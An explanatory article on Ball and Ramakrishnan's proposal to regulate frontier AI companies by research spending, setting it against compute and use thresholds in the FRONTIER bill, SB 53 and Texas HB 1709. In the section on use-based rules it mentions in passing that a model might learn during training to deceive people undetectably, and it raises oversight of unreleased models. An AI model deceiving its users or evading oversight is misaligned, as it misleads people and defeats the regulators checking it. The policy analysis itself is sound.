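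#### Problems with models and uses as triggers

Laws that cover models usually apply to those trained with more than a set amount of computing, usually 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the amount of computing used in training is an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Models can also improve by spending more time on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

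Automated AI research makes the problem worse. Suppose a company uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. The new model might fall below the computing threshold even though it is just as dangerous. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover the new model.

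A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. But companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, and the government currently relies on the companies to find them.

A different problem with rules on particular uses is that a user can't detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. Such rules can also burden huge numbers of ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business to write an impact assessment just because it had advertised a job on social media.

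#### How it would work for an unreleased model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise a bank itself because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly, whereas they can approve a drug once because it doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Under this approach, an AI company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. This would cover every model the company was "training, storing, or deploying". Anthropic would therefore have to include its unreleased Model 2 in the next report if it had found anything of that kind in it. If Anthropic decided before then to give Model 2 much more control over training runs, it might have to report that decision too.

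A court would not need to decide whether Anthropic had released Model 2, used it "extensively" or only tested it. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a company that quietly abolishes its safety committee.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill already set their strictest duties by company size, and a supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill for tying coverage to investment in AI research. But both require the company to have trained, or started training, a model above the computing threshold. They also have revenue tests, whereas a test based only on spending would cover a laboratory that sold nothing.

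#### Objections

A company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The split would also be easy to notice, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

They take more seriously the objection that a spending test would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies wouldn't be enough. They think those rules would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for the cheap models.

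Automated research could make this worse too. If AI made frontier research ten times cheaper, a company might reach the frontier for $300 million and never meet the spending test. Spending is probably still a better trigger than computing, since companies change more slowly than training methods, but Congress would have to let a regulator raise or lower the figure.

The proposal also leaves open what companies would have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, without choosing between them. If companies only had to disclose, the government would still depend on their word about models that nobody else can see. Regulating the company would bring its unreleased models under the rules, but independent inspectors would still have to go inside and check them.
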